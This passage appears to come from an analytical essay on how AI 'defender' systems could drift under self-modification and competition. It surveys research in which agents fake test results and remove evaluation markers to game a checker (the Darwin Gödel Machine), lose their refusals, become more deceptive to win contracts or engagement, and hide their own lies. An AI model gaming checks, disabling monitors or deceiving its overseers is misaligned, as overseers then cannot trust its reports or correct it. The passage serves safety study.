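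Systems that share with people and do nothing else to protect sharing lose out to selfish ones, as in the growth example. Sharing systems do better if they refuse to trade with systems that don't share. But when every system shares, one that drops this rule does just as well as the rest. Systems without the rule can therefore spread, and selfish systems can then return without being refused trade. Adding a second rule, against trading with systems that don't enforce the first, leaves the same problem, because a system can drop the second rule without penalty when all the others enforce the first.

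Chassang's solution is a rule that includes itself, under which systems trade only with those that share and follow this same rule. Suppose these "norm enforcers" give people a share $s$ of their output, and a fraction $\epsilon$ of the population turns selfish. The enforcers' fitness is $(1-s)(1-\epsilon)$, because they trade only with each other. The selfish systems' fitness is at most $\epsilon$. The enforcers win whenever

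$$\epsilon < \frac{1-s}{2-s}.$$

If defenders share 5% of their output, they can defeat invaders who make up to about 49% of the population. If they share half, they can still defeat invaders who make up less than a third. A careless minority of 1% would die out instead of taking over.

However, Chassang also proves that if systems keep changing type at random, the population is selfish nearly all the time in the long run. With 100 systems, a 5% cost and very rare changes, the enforcers would be in charge only about 0.6% of the time. The selfish systems have an advantage because they don't bear the cost of sharing, so they can take over with a smaller invasion than the enforcers need.

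For a defender, this long-run result may matter less than it seems. With the same numbers, a single selfish newcomer has less than a one in $10^{28}$ chance of taking over. Even with one newcomer every second, the wait for a takeover would be far longer than the age of the universe. The main danger is that many systems change at once, for instance because they all install the same faulty update. Frequent self-modification would make this much more likely.

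Chassang proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, which share and enforce only when they are a large enough majority and otherwise act selfishly. In theory, they resist repeated changes better. In simulations with language models, they kept sharing at a higher level, although it still declined. This is a troubling plan for defenders because people would lose their protection just when hostile systems were winning. It would also be hard to distinguish a pragmatic defender that would resume protecting people once it was back in a large enough majority from one that never would.

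Refusing to trade also works only against systems that need a trading partner, so an attacker with its own data centres and power supply could ignore the boycott. The enforcers must be able to see each other's principles, which gives a defender a new reason to change its own.

### Giving up goals to win allies

A single agent that judges each change to itself by its present goals usually has good reason to keep those goals. Omohundro allowed an exception for an agent that adopts revenge as a goal to deter rivals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, extend this exception to promises, bargaining and alliances. They argue that an agent may rewrite its utility function if other agents can at least partly see that function, the agent cares how they treat it, and it expects the change to serve its old goals.

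Suppose a defender asks a bank's AI for data about an attack and promises to help the bank later. Once it has the data, helping would only use up its resources. The bank's AI foresees this and refuses. If the defender visibly rewrites its goals so that it cares about keeping promises, the bank's AI can trust it. Both are then better off, so the rewrite was a good decision even by the defender's original goals.

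Such changes don't always make an agent more honest. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent known to be unable to lie can lose the ability to keep secrets. If an honest defender confirms that its strong sites are strong, attackers can work out where to strike from its silence about the others.

A few useful changes might leave a defender's main purpose intact. In what Miller and colleagues call a hyper-competitive environment, they expect agents to give up nearly all their original goals. They define such an environment by four assumptions:

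1. Many AI systems compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
2. A system that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
3. Every system has access to the same technology.
4. The systems don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

Suppose a system gives weight $p$ to influencing others favourably, for instance by being a loyal ally, and weight $1-p$ to everything else. All else being equal, others prefer an ally with a $p$ of 0.51 to one with a $p$ of 0.50, and a third system can then offer 0.52. A system that stops raising its $p$ loses allies, then resources, and then dies, so $p$ approaches 1.

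Miller and colleagues think the original goal would probably keep a little weight, because an agent would have arranged to accept only changes that served that goal. So little weight might not help people much. If a defender gave 99% of its weight to its allies' interests and 1% to people's, it would side with the allies unless people had more than 99 times as much at stake.

Several reasonable steps can even turn a goal into its opposite. In one of their examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker agree to value both products equally. A powerful third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They accept because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips by their shared standard, and so the paperclip maker ends up hating paperclips.

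A defender could protect itself by accepting only changes that look good by all its past goals as well as its present ones. But potential allies would then trust it less, since it would still be partly loyal to its old goals.

How far this argument applies to a defender depends on the four assumptions. Competition for limited resources seems likely, although a defender with a guaranteed public budget would face less of it than one that had to earn its computing power.

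The assumption that slightly weaker systems die is much less plausible, at least early on. In the growth example, a 5% disadvantage takes 94 generations to reduce the protective share to half, and a defender that starts with far more resources than its rivals can survive some inefficiency from staying loyal to people. The assumption would become more realistic if the defender lost its lead and a small advantage could decide a direct attack.

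Competitors don't have equal technology today, since the leading laboratories have models that others can't use. Their technology would become more equal if discoveries spread quickly, and Miller and colleagues suggest that it might become fully equal if competitors eventually learned everything useful there is to know. A defender would therefore face the strongest pressure late in the contest, when its overseers might find its design hardest to understand.

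The argument also requires that others can observe a system's goals. Present systems can't reliably show their goals, so they would gain more from appearing to be loyal allies than from becoming loyal. Better tools for reading goals would help defenders recognise trustworthy partners and help people check their defenders, but would also let rivals reward a defender for abandoning people.

The model assumes that systems don't coordinate, and people could do more to change this than any of its other assumptions. Defenders could agree on a maximum value of $p$, so that each kept a large part of its original goals. Each would have an incentive to cheat by raising $p$ in a way that only one valuable ally could see. A treaty enforced by shared hardware, like Consensus-1 in AI 2027, could make cheating harder. People would still need to help write and check such a treaty, because AI systems that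 agreed to preserve their own goals would have no reason to insist that those goals include protecting people.

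## Experiments with AI agents that modify themselves

Mathematical models can show how goal drift adds up over many rewrites, but not how much a real AI system drifts in each one. Since 2025, several research groups have let AI agents modify themselves and measured what changed. None of the agents was a defender or had rivals, so the experiments mainly test whether an agent stays the same without competitive pressure to change. The answer depends on which part of itself the agent can change, and on whether researchers measure what it writes about its values or what it does.

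### Rewriting instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a language model reads before every conversation) and tools for rewriting it. In each round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a new one and tested the draft in conversations with a copy of itself. It then either adopted the draft or declared that it had finished. If the model didn't stop on its own, the run normally ended after 20 versions.

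In some runs the model was told to make a better version of itself, in some it was told to make itself happier, and in some it was given no goal. Each model did three runs of each kind, for a total of 54.

Both Claude models chose to stop in all nine of their runs, usually within three versions. GPT-4o stopped in one of its nine. But nine runs is a small sample, and a model that stopped 72% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of stopping in all nine.

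The values that the models wrote into their prompts were fairly stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, starting with the first version. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and the final prompt still expressed these values. No model adopted deception, manipulation or power-seeking as a value, even when it had no assigned goal.

But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped at least one of four groups of terms found in an earlier version of its prompt: honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight, none of which concern harm: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Sonnet would probably still refuse dangerous requests, because it was trained to. A defender that trimmed its instructions like this would rely on its training alone.

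The weights never changed, so the same model wrote every version in a run. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The stability may therefore show mainly that an unchanged model keeps describing itself the same way. That is encouraging for a defender that changes only its instructions, but it provides little evidence about one that retrains itself.

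Stroganov then checked whether the revisions had improved anything. He sampled revisions from the runs in which the model was asked for a better version. For each one, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. Stroganov counted the choice only if the model picked the same answer when the order was reversed.

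| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | New version better | Old version better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o kept rewriting its prompt without any detectable effect on its answers. It described its fiftieth version as a "remarkable evolution", although it had mostly swapped headings and adjectives, such as "Dynamic" for "Adaptive". GPT-5.1's revisions made its answers worse more often than better, and it failed to detect this. In 631 notes about their changes, the models never mentioned that a single test conversation might be misleading. A defender that judged its own upgrades this way could accumulate harmful changes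 while rating each one as an improvement.

Most of the Claude models' gains came from their first revision, so they lost little by stopping early. A defender that stopped early would stay close to the version people had tested, but the experiment had no rival that could exploit its stopping early. Each model judged its own answers, so the check shows only whether the model could see a difference, not whether the answers became more accurate or safer.

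*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) studied what agents built after being assigned values, whereas Stroganov's models wrote their own. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and spent 15 sessions improving a program. At the start of every session, the agent read a short statement of values taken from a psychological theory. The statement for "openness", which the theory treats as the opposite of "conservation", told the agent to prefer bold changes to small, safe ones.

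When the values stayed fixed, openness agents scored higher across six coding tasks than agents with no assigned values, and conservation agents scored lower. The openness agents also wrote longer programs. On a task of finding formulas to fit data, their programs averaged about 2,000 lines, compared with 890 for conservation agents. If a similar instruction made a defender stronger, its overseers might have more than twice as much code to check.

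On one task, a programming contest problem, Liang and colleagues also let the agents revise their values between sessions. The openness agents' average score fell from 571,927 to 557,242, while the conservation agents' average rose from 511,544 to 536,851. The gap between the best and worst of the six groups shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. The revised value statements grew to several times their original length, and most became specific to the task.

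This resembles the contraction in Goertzel's work on metagoals, in which where a system settles depends on the rewriting process rather than its starting goals. But agents can converge on similar scores without converging on similar values. If the agents had found whatever values scored best, the openness group shouldn't have got worse. Perhaps the original instruction had less influence as the agents added practical notes around it. If a defender lost a commitment this way, the loss would be hard to notice because the words might still be there.

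Liang and colleagues kept the safety rules out of the agents' reach and restored them before every session, so the experiment can't show whether the agents would have revised those rules too.

### Learning from memory

An agent can also change by saving notes about past work and reading them later. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for self-improvement that makes an agent harmful in ways nobody intended. They looked for it in agents that changed their own memory, tools, workflow or weights.

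In one test, a coding agent worked on a set of 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved notes on strategies that seemed to help. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the notes in its prompt. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model's weights hadn't changed and the notes came from legitimate work.

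The notes may not have caused the whole drop. Shao and colleagues compared the agent with its notes to the same agent without them, and any long passage about completing tasks might make a model less likely to refuse. Liang and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by giving one group of agents irrelevant text about as long as the value statements.

Another test simulated a customer service agent that kept a record of how customers rated it. It behaved well for more than 50 rounds. It then gave a refund to a customer who had no good reason for one, and the customer rated it highly. By round 60, it was handing out refunds freely. Overseers who checked such an agent at rounds 50 and 100 would have missed the change for 40 rounds.

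Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in which an agent's record of past successes pointed towards a bad decision. Seven leading models made the bad decision about 72% of the time on average, and never did so without the record. In one case, a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked well before. The researchers chose these memories to be misleading, so the tests show how strongly memories can influence an agent but not how often it would acquire such memories on its own.

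A defender could learn similar lessons from its owners. Suppose it blocks a harmless program along with an attack, and the owners praise it for the quick response. It might learn that blocking more programs is always better, even if one of them runs a hospital's equipment.

### Building tools and workflows

Some agents write small programs for themselves and reuse them. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks to test whether they would reuse these programs safely. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive of files. The second was similar but called for more care, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a file designed to overwrite part of the operating system.

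Agents built on eight leading models handled the riskier job unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Some failures came from a flaw in the tool, and others from careless use of a sound tool. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records and then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

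Agents also adopted other people's tools too readily. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused 27 of the 371 samples, or about 7%, and GPT-4o refused one. A rival could exploit this by planting malicious code where a defender looks for new tools.

These figures show that an agent that keeps adding tools can also keep adding weaknesses. They don't measure drift, because Shao and colleagues didn't compare the agents with earlier versions of themselves.

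In the workflow experiment, a program searched over 20 rounds for the workflow that solved the most coding problems. A workflow is the sequence of steps an agent follows, such as drafting, reviewing and choosing an answer. The agent refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code with its original workflow and 5.6% with the improved one.

Nothing in the new workflow looked dangerous. The agent simply made three attempts at each task and picked the best one. But a refusal looks like a poor answer beside a complete program. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time, and the agent picked a refusal only when it had nothing else, it would refuse

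$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

of the time, or 4.8%. That is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Attempts by the same model aren't really independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows how a defender could lose most of its refusals without any change in the underlying model.

### Rewriting code

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code more freely. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started an archive with one simple coding agent. In each round, an agent from the archive studied its own failures, proposed a new feature and edited its code to add it. The new version joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code. The program usually picked agents that scored well and had produced few descendants, but it could pick any agent in the archive.

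After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20%. On a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying model stayed the same. When Zhang and colleagues later swapped in a newer model, the improved code raised its score on the software problems from 19.0% to 59.5%. A defender might therefore keep many of its improvements when it moves to a new model.

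Performance fell twice in the lineage that produced the best agent. This fits Harris's point that a program that does poorly at first can have the best descendants. A defender could explore in the same way if it kept its weaker versions in an isolated archive and left a proven version in operation.

Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour, but they chose among versions of the machine only by coding scores, which wouldn't show whether a version had become less likely to refuse harmful requests. One of the machine's improvements was to make several attempts at a task and pick the best, much like the workflow that refused so few harmful requests in Shao's experiment.

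In a separate run, the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed its own evaluation. The underlying model sometimes wrote that it had run a set of tests and that they had all passed, when it hadn't run anything. To get the machine to fix this, Zhang and colleagues added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker also appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool's output, and the agent lost points.

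One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It did this by removing the markers, which it had been told not to change. The checker could then no longer detect invented results, but the model still produced them. Another agent reduced the problem without cheating but scored 1.67, so selecting by score alone would have favored the agent that cheated.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and report that cheating was more common when the agents could see that code. They caught this case because the archive recorded every change. A defender could do the same on a larger scale by disabling the alarms that count successful break-ins, much as an AI guard could, under Everitt's theorem, switch off its cameras without changing its goal.

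Newer systems leave less time to catch such changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem. A defender that did this during an attack would run new code before anyone could inspect it.

### Retraining weights

Shao and colleagues found the steadiest decline in safety in models that trained themselves. They studied Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. In all four models they tested, the share of harmful requests handled safely fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Two of these models specialised in coding, and their refusal rates for harmful code requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%.

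Shao and colleagues also repeated the training on two of the models and tested their safety every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety trended downward throughout, and no single event like the refund explained the decline. It fell even when the problems a model invented contained nothing openly harmful. Training rewarded the models for solving problems, and apparently nothing in it helped preserve their refusals.

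A computer-use agent that designed its own training exercises also became less safe overall. It completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of test cases before training and 55.3% after. On phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. In one category, tests involving CAPTCHAs, the rate fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. Each category had only about 14 cases, so the overall rates are more reliable than the category rates.

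Most of the self-trained models were small, and none was very safe to begin with, so a leading company's best model might lose less safety. But even a modest decline could matter if it continued. One model's share of safe responses fell from 64.0% to 59.5%, a relative drop of about 7%. If ten successive rounds of training each had the same proportional effect, the share would end up at about 31%.

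### Stated values and safe behaviour

Stroganov measured what models wrote about their values, and GPT-4o's stated values lasted through 100 revisions. Shao and colleagues measured how agents responded to dangerous requests, and their coding agent lost nearly half its refusals after three rounds. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a system can be stable in one of these ways without being stable in the other.

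An agent's behaviour depends on its memories of past success, how it chooses between answers, and its weights, as well as on sentences such as "avoid causing harm". In the workflow experiment, the agent would have discarded the refusals even if all three attempts had come from a model that sincerely described itself as careful. Words can also change while behaviour stays the same, as when GPT-4o kept replacing one adjective with another.

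The two studies also differed in what encouraged the agents to change. Stroganov's models had fixed weights and no outside score to raise, while Shao's agents kept whatever helped them complete tasks, which refusing rarely does. The studies might therefore have reached different results even if both had measured behaviour.

Value stability is about what a system does, so Stroganov's result is weak evidence that a defender would have it. None of these studies tracked both stated values and safe behaviour in the same agents, though this would be fairly easy to do. Researchers could ask Shao's coding agent to describe its values before and after it built up its memory, and give it the harmful requests both times. They could also run safety tests on GPT-4o with its first, twentieth and hundredth prompts. Stroganov recommends a similar comparison. If an agent kept describing the same values while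 it refused fewer and fewer harmful requests, overseers would know not to rely on a defender's description of its values.

Worse behaviour doesn't prove that an agent's goals have changed. When Shao and colleagues told agents to check whether a software project was safe before turning it into a tool, one model's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 68.5%. The model could evidently recognise many of the dangers but hadn't been looking for them. Either problem in a defender would harm the people who depended on it, but engineers could fix inattention more easily than changed goals.

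### Detecting and reversing drift

Shao and colleagues tested simple repairs for the changes to memory, workflow and weights. All three improved safety, but none restored it to its original level. The researchers added a sentence telling the agent with a memory to treat its notes as reference material and make its own decisions. They reminded the agent with an improved workflow to consider safety when choosing an answer, and gave the self-trained model a short period of extra safety training.

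| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Weights | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

The two reminders recovered only about a quarter of what the agents had lost. The extra training recovered more than two-thirds, but the loss was much smaller to begin with, and the training would use computing power that a defender might need for other work.

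Catching drift early could make large repairs unnecessary. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring system on a small language model that revised its own answers. They used 189 tasks, split equally among coding, mathematics and questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods. After each answer, the system gave the model feedback and prompted it for a better answer, for up to 20 cycles. The model's weights didn't change, so this was a much shallower kind of self-improvement than retraining.

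SAHOO calculates a Goal Drift Index, which measures how far the current answer has moved from the first one:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}.$$

Each $\Delta$ measures a difference. The meaning term compares numerical representations of the two answers. The distribution term compares the overall pattern of recent answers with the original pattern. The other two terms compare layout and word choice. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the alarm threshold, 0.44, using a small set of practice tasks on which people had judged whether the answers had drifted.

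The process stops as soon as any of these things happens:

- the index rises above 0.44;
- an answer breaks every rule set for the task;
- the estimated risk of losing earlier improvements gets too high;
- quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row;
- the model reaches the maximum number of cycles.

Quality rose by 18.3% on coding and 16.8% on mathematics, but by only 3.8% on truthfulness. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas, below the threshold. The model broke none of the rules in coding or mathematics, but broke them 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, including 91 fabrications. This is discouraging for a defender, because honest reporting is harder to check than working code and would matter at least as much.

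Sahoo and colleagues expect that a system without these safeguards would drift more, but they didn't test one, so it's unclear whether the safeguards prevented drift or there was little to prevent. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% and 91.5%. Its count of 173 out of 189 matches the higher figure.

A defender's overseers should copy the index's practice of always comparing the system with its starting point. If each revision moved a system 0.05 further in the same direction, a monitor that compared each version only with the previous one would never measure a change larger than 0.05, whereas one that compared it with the original would raise the alarm at the ninth revision.

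But distance from the original is a poor measure of danger. If a defender's answer changed from "block this program" to "do not block this program", the vocabulary and layout would barely change, and the numerical representation of the meaning might not change much either. The index could be only 0.1 even though the decision had reversed, while a harmless translation into another language could score much higher. Overseers would do better to keep a fixed set of test incidents and count how often each new version decides differently from the original.

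Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a fault present from the start. If a defender began with the wrong goals, a low score could mean only that those goals had not changed.

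## Experiments with AI systems under competition

Shao and colleagues found that agents that modified themselves could stop refusing many requests they had previously refused, even without rivals. Other researchers have put AI systems into contests where success determines which systems people copy, retrain or rewrite. The systems usually get better at whatever helps them win, and often get worse at things nobody rewards, such as honesty.

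None of these contests includes a defender facing hostile rivals. The agents do arithmetic, write advertisements, bid for contracts or share out money, and they have no way to disable each other. The results provide evidence about whether competition changes AI systems in unwanted ways, but very little about whether a defender could win.

### A market that charged for length

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tried to create natural selection among AI agents in as simple a setup as possible. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one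 with an altered copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran two kinds of market, ten times each. In one, the only charge was a fine of 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, it was one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote. The agents got no feedback and had no memory. Neither they nor the model that altered the prompts had any information about these rules, so nothing in the experiment could have planned to exploit them.

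A third set of ten runs, with no money and no selection, served as a control to show what repeated rewriting does by itself. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for length | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
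| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The payment rules explain both results. In the first market, errors cost 500 units, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the second, length cost money. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each time and went bankrupt in the fifth round, but one that wrote fewer than 100 could survive indefinitely even if every answer was wrong. Late prompts in the first market included instructions to double-check calculations, while one in the second read "You are a silent calculator".

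Accuracy fell in the second market although nothing there rewarded wrong answers. Biologists call two traits correlated when they tend to change together because they share a cause, so selection on one also changes the other. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out their working, and across all 1,751 agents the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The correlation was nearly as strong in the control, so it comes from the model rather than the markets.

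The rise in the control wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. Some of the improvement under fines may therefore have come from rewriting rather than selection. The charge for length worked against that tendency, so the fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection. In eight of the ten runs with that charge, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

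Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and their agents never interacted with each other. The experiment shows that selection can quickly degrade a trait that nobody meant to change, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real markets.

### What charging for delay would do to caution

A defender's caution may depend on time much as accuracy depends on length. Suppose a defender sees suspicious activity on a hospital's network. A cautious version spends ten minutes finding out what the affected machine does before disconnecting it, while a hasty version disconnects it at once. If owners pay for stopped attacks and deduct money for every minute of delay, the hasty version earns more, and owners will copy it.

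Penalizing mistakes as well could prevent this, but the penalty might have to be very large. Suppose each minute of delay carries a penalty of one unit, and a ten-minute check prevents one wrongful disconnection in every 200 incidents. The checks add 2,000 units of delay penalties for each mistake they prevent, so they reduce the total penalty only if each mistake is penalized by more than 2,000 units. If owners discover only a quarter of the mistakes, the penalty for each discovered mistake has to exceed 8,000 units.

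Hostile rivals would make the imbalance worse. An attacker benefits when a defender misses an attack, but it never penalizes the defender for disconnecting a hospital by mistake. Competition with attackers would therefore select for defenders that catch attacks but not for defenders that avoid false alarms, so people would have to penalize false alarms themselves.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* argues that competition between agents rewards those that skip safety checks, though it doesn't measure the effect. It also argues that a population can become less safe even when each agent passes its own safety test. Owners would then need to track how common cautious versions are, as well as test each version. Engineers could also limit the damage from selection for speed by reducing the delay that caution causes, for example by giving the defender a current list of machines it must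 not disconnect.

### Winning customers, votes and attention

Pilgrim's agents changed only through their prompts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead retrained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using three kinds of contest: selling products, winning votes and attracting attention on social media.

For each real product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o mini played twenty readers with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to produce messages like the winner. A second version of the method, which worked slightly better on average, also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o checked messages from before and after training for false or misleading claims.

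The results for the second version were:

| Contest | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

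Dishonesty rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

The paper's best-known result is a 7.5% gain in social media engagement alongside a 188.6% rise in disinformation. Both figures are for Qwen, and the rise amounts to about three more misleading posts per hundred. The other two headline pairs are less well matched. The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and the 4.9% gain in votes is for Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation is for Qwen. Properly matched results still show deception or disinformation rising alongside performance.

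Even a small rise could matter in a defender. If its owners read a hundred of its reports a day and rewarded the most reassuring ones, a change like Qwen's would increase the number of misleading reports from about two a day to about five.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's, in 520 of 925 comparisons. But Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, so success doesn't always require dishonesty. Because El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, some of the increase may come from the extra training rather than the readers' preferences. A control like Pilgrim's, with winners picked at random, would separate the two effects.

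In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found a similar trade-off in bargaining. They trained Qwen3-8B to make as much money as possible, and it became a stronger but less honest negotiator. When they trained buyer and seller together, the two became so aggressive that their total gains from trade fell below those of the untrained agents.

Five models that the same study tested without further training also misled each other, but they didn't earn more by doing so. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the seller, knew the buyer's price limit and the buyer didn't know the seller's, it got only about 29% of the gains from trade. Models may therefore be dishonest before competition gives them a reason to be, and training for profit can make them more dishonest.

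Training for business results doesn't always make models more deceptive. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of such training raised the rate of deception by only two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The run was short, and longer training might have had more effect. In the same study, fine-tuning a model for honesty made it lie less often, so developers can reduce deception if they are willing to reward honesty.

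### Rewriting instructions to win contracts

An agent can also learn from a contest by rewriting its own instructions, as a self-modifying defender might after an attack. In *Evolving Deception*, agents built on six leading models competed for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each agent had information about its own abilities, costs and limits, but the client, played by GPT-4o, received only the bidders' statements. An auditor, also GPT-4o, had access to everything and counted the false claims. After bidding, each agent used the transcript to analyze why it had won or lost, then revised its instructions.

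The agents won far more often after the revision. When nobody had told them whether they could deceive, their success rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. They also became more deceptive. GPT-5, for example, won 48% of contracts, up from 6%, and used deception in 78% of its turns, up from 64%.

The agents already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before any revision, so competition didn't create this deception from nothing. Each agent revised its instructions only once, so the experiment can't show whether deception would have kept growing, levelled off or declined with more revisions.

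It is also unclear whether the extra deception caused the extra wins. The researchers told some agents to aim for honesty when revising their instructions, and these agents also won often, with Gemini 2.5 Pro winning every contract. But they still made false claims. Gemini and Kimi-K2 did so in only about 40% of their turns, yet they made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without such guidance. They seem to have made more false claims in fewer turns, so we can't tell from this experiment how a truthful agent would have done.

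Dishonest methods also transferred better to new situations. Instructions that Qwen developed when encouraged to deceive won every contract in nine unfamiliar scenarios, while those it developed when guided toward honesty won 67%. This is plausible because an agent can exaggerate its abilities in any business, but an honest pitch has to fit what the agent can do.

Like the client, the owner of a defender often reads claims without seeing the facts behind them. Asking the defender whether it has lied may not help for long. Agents without special guidance recognised all their own deception when asked about it. After they were encouraged to deceive and revised their own instructions, Gemini and Qwen failed to acknowledge about 30% of their deception. Some agents had come to describe their false claims as legitimate strategy. Evidence the defender can't edit would be a better guide to whether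 it has lied.

### Selection by alignment tests

Developers could respond by testing each version's values and copying only the versions that pass. Harris's mathematical model suggests that this can select for deception as well as capability. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulated this process using populations of simple mathematical models instead of real language models.

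Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has one score for its true value to the world and another for how good it looks on the test. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models with better test scores leave more descendants, while true value has no direct effect on reproduction.

In the simplest version, a single number $\rho$ measures how closely test scores follow true value, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

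$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

Before selection, the share of beliefs that only look good is 25% for a useless test, about 10% for a test with $\rho$ of 0.8, and zero for a perfect test. After many generations of selection by a useless test, the share rose from 25% to about 35%, because the test removed beliefs that looked bad and left more room for those that only looked good.

A more elaborate version drew beliefs from three groups, which were mostly good, mostly neutral and mostly deceptive. When 10% of the available beliefs came from the deceptive group, about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 32% includes every harmful belief that looked good on the test, and some of those came from the other two groups. The rise from 25% to 35% is a fairer measure of the effect of selection, because it uses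 the same definition throughout.

Eicher then tried several remedies:

- **Better evaluators**, whose scores followed true value more closely over time, reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. But the models' test scores also fell, which could make them less competitive.
- **Changing the test** to target common deceptive beliefs didn't help by itself, and average true value fell.
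- **Mutation**, which gave new models some beliefs their parents lacked, raised test scores by more than any other single change.

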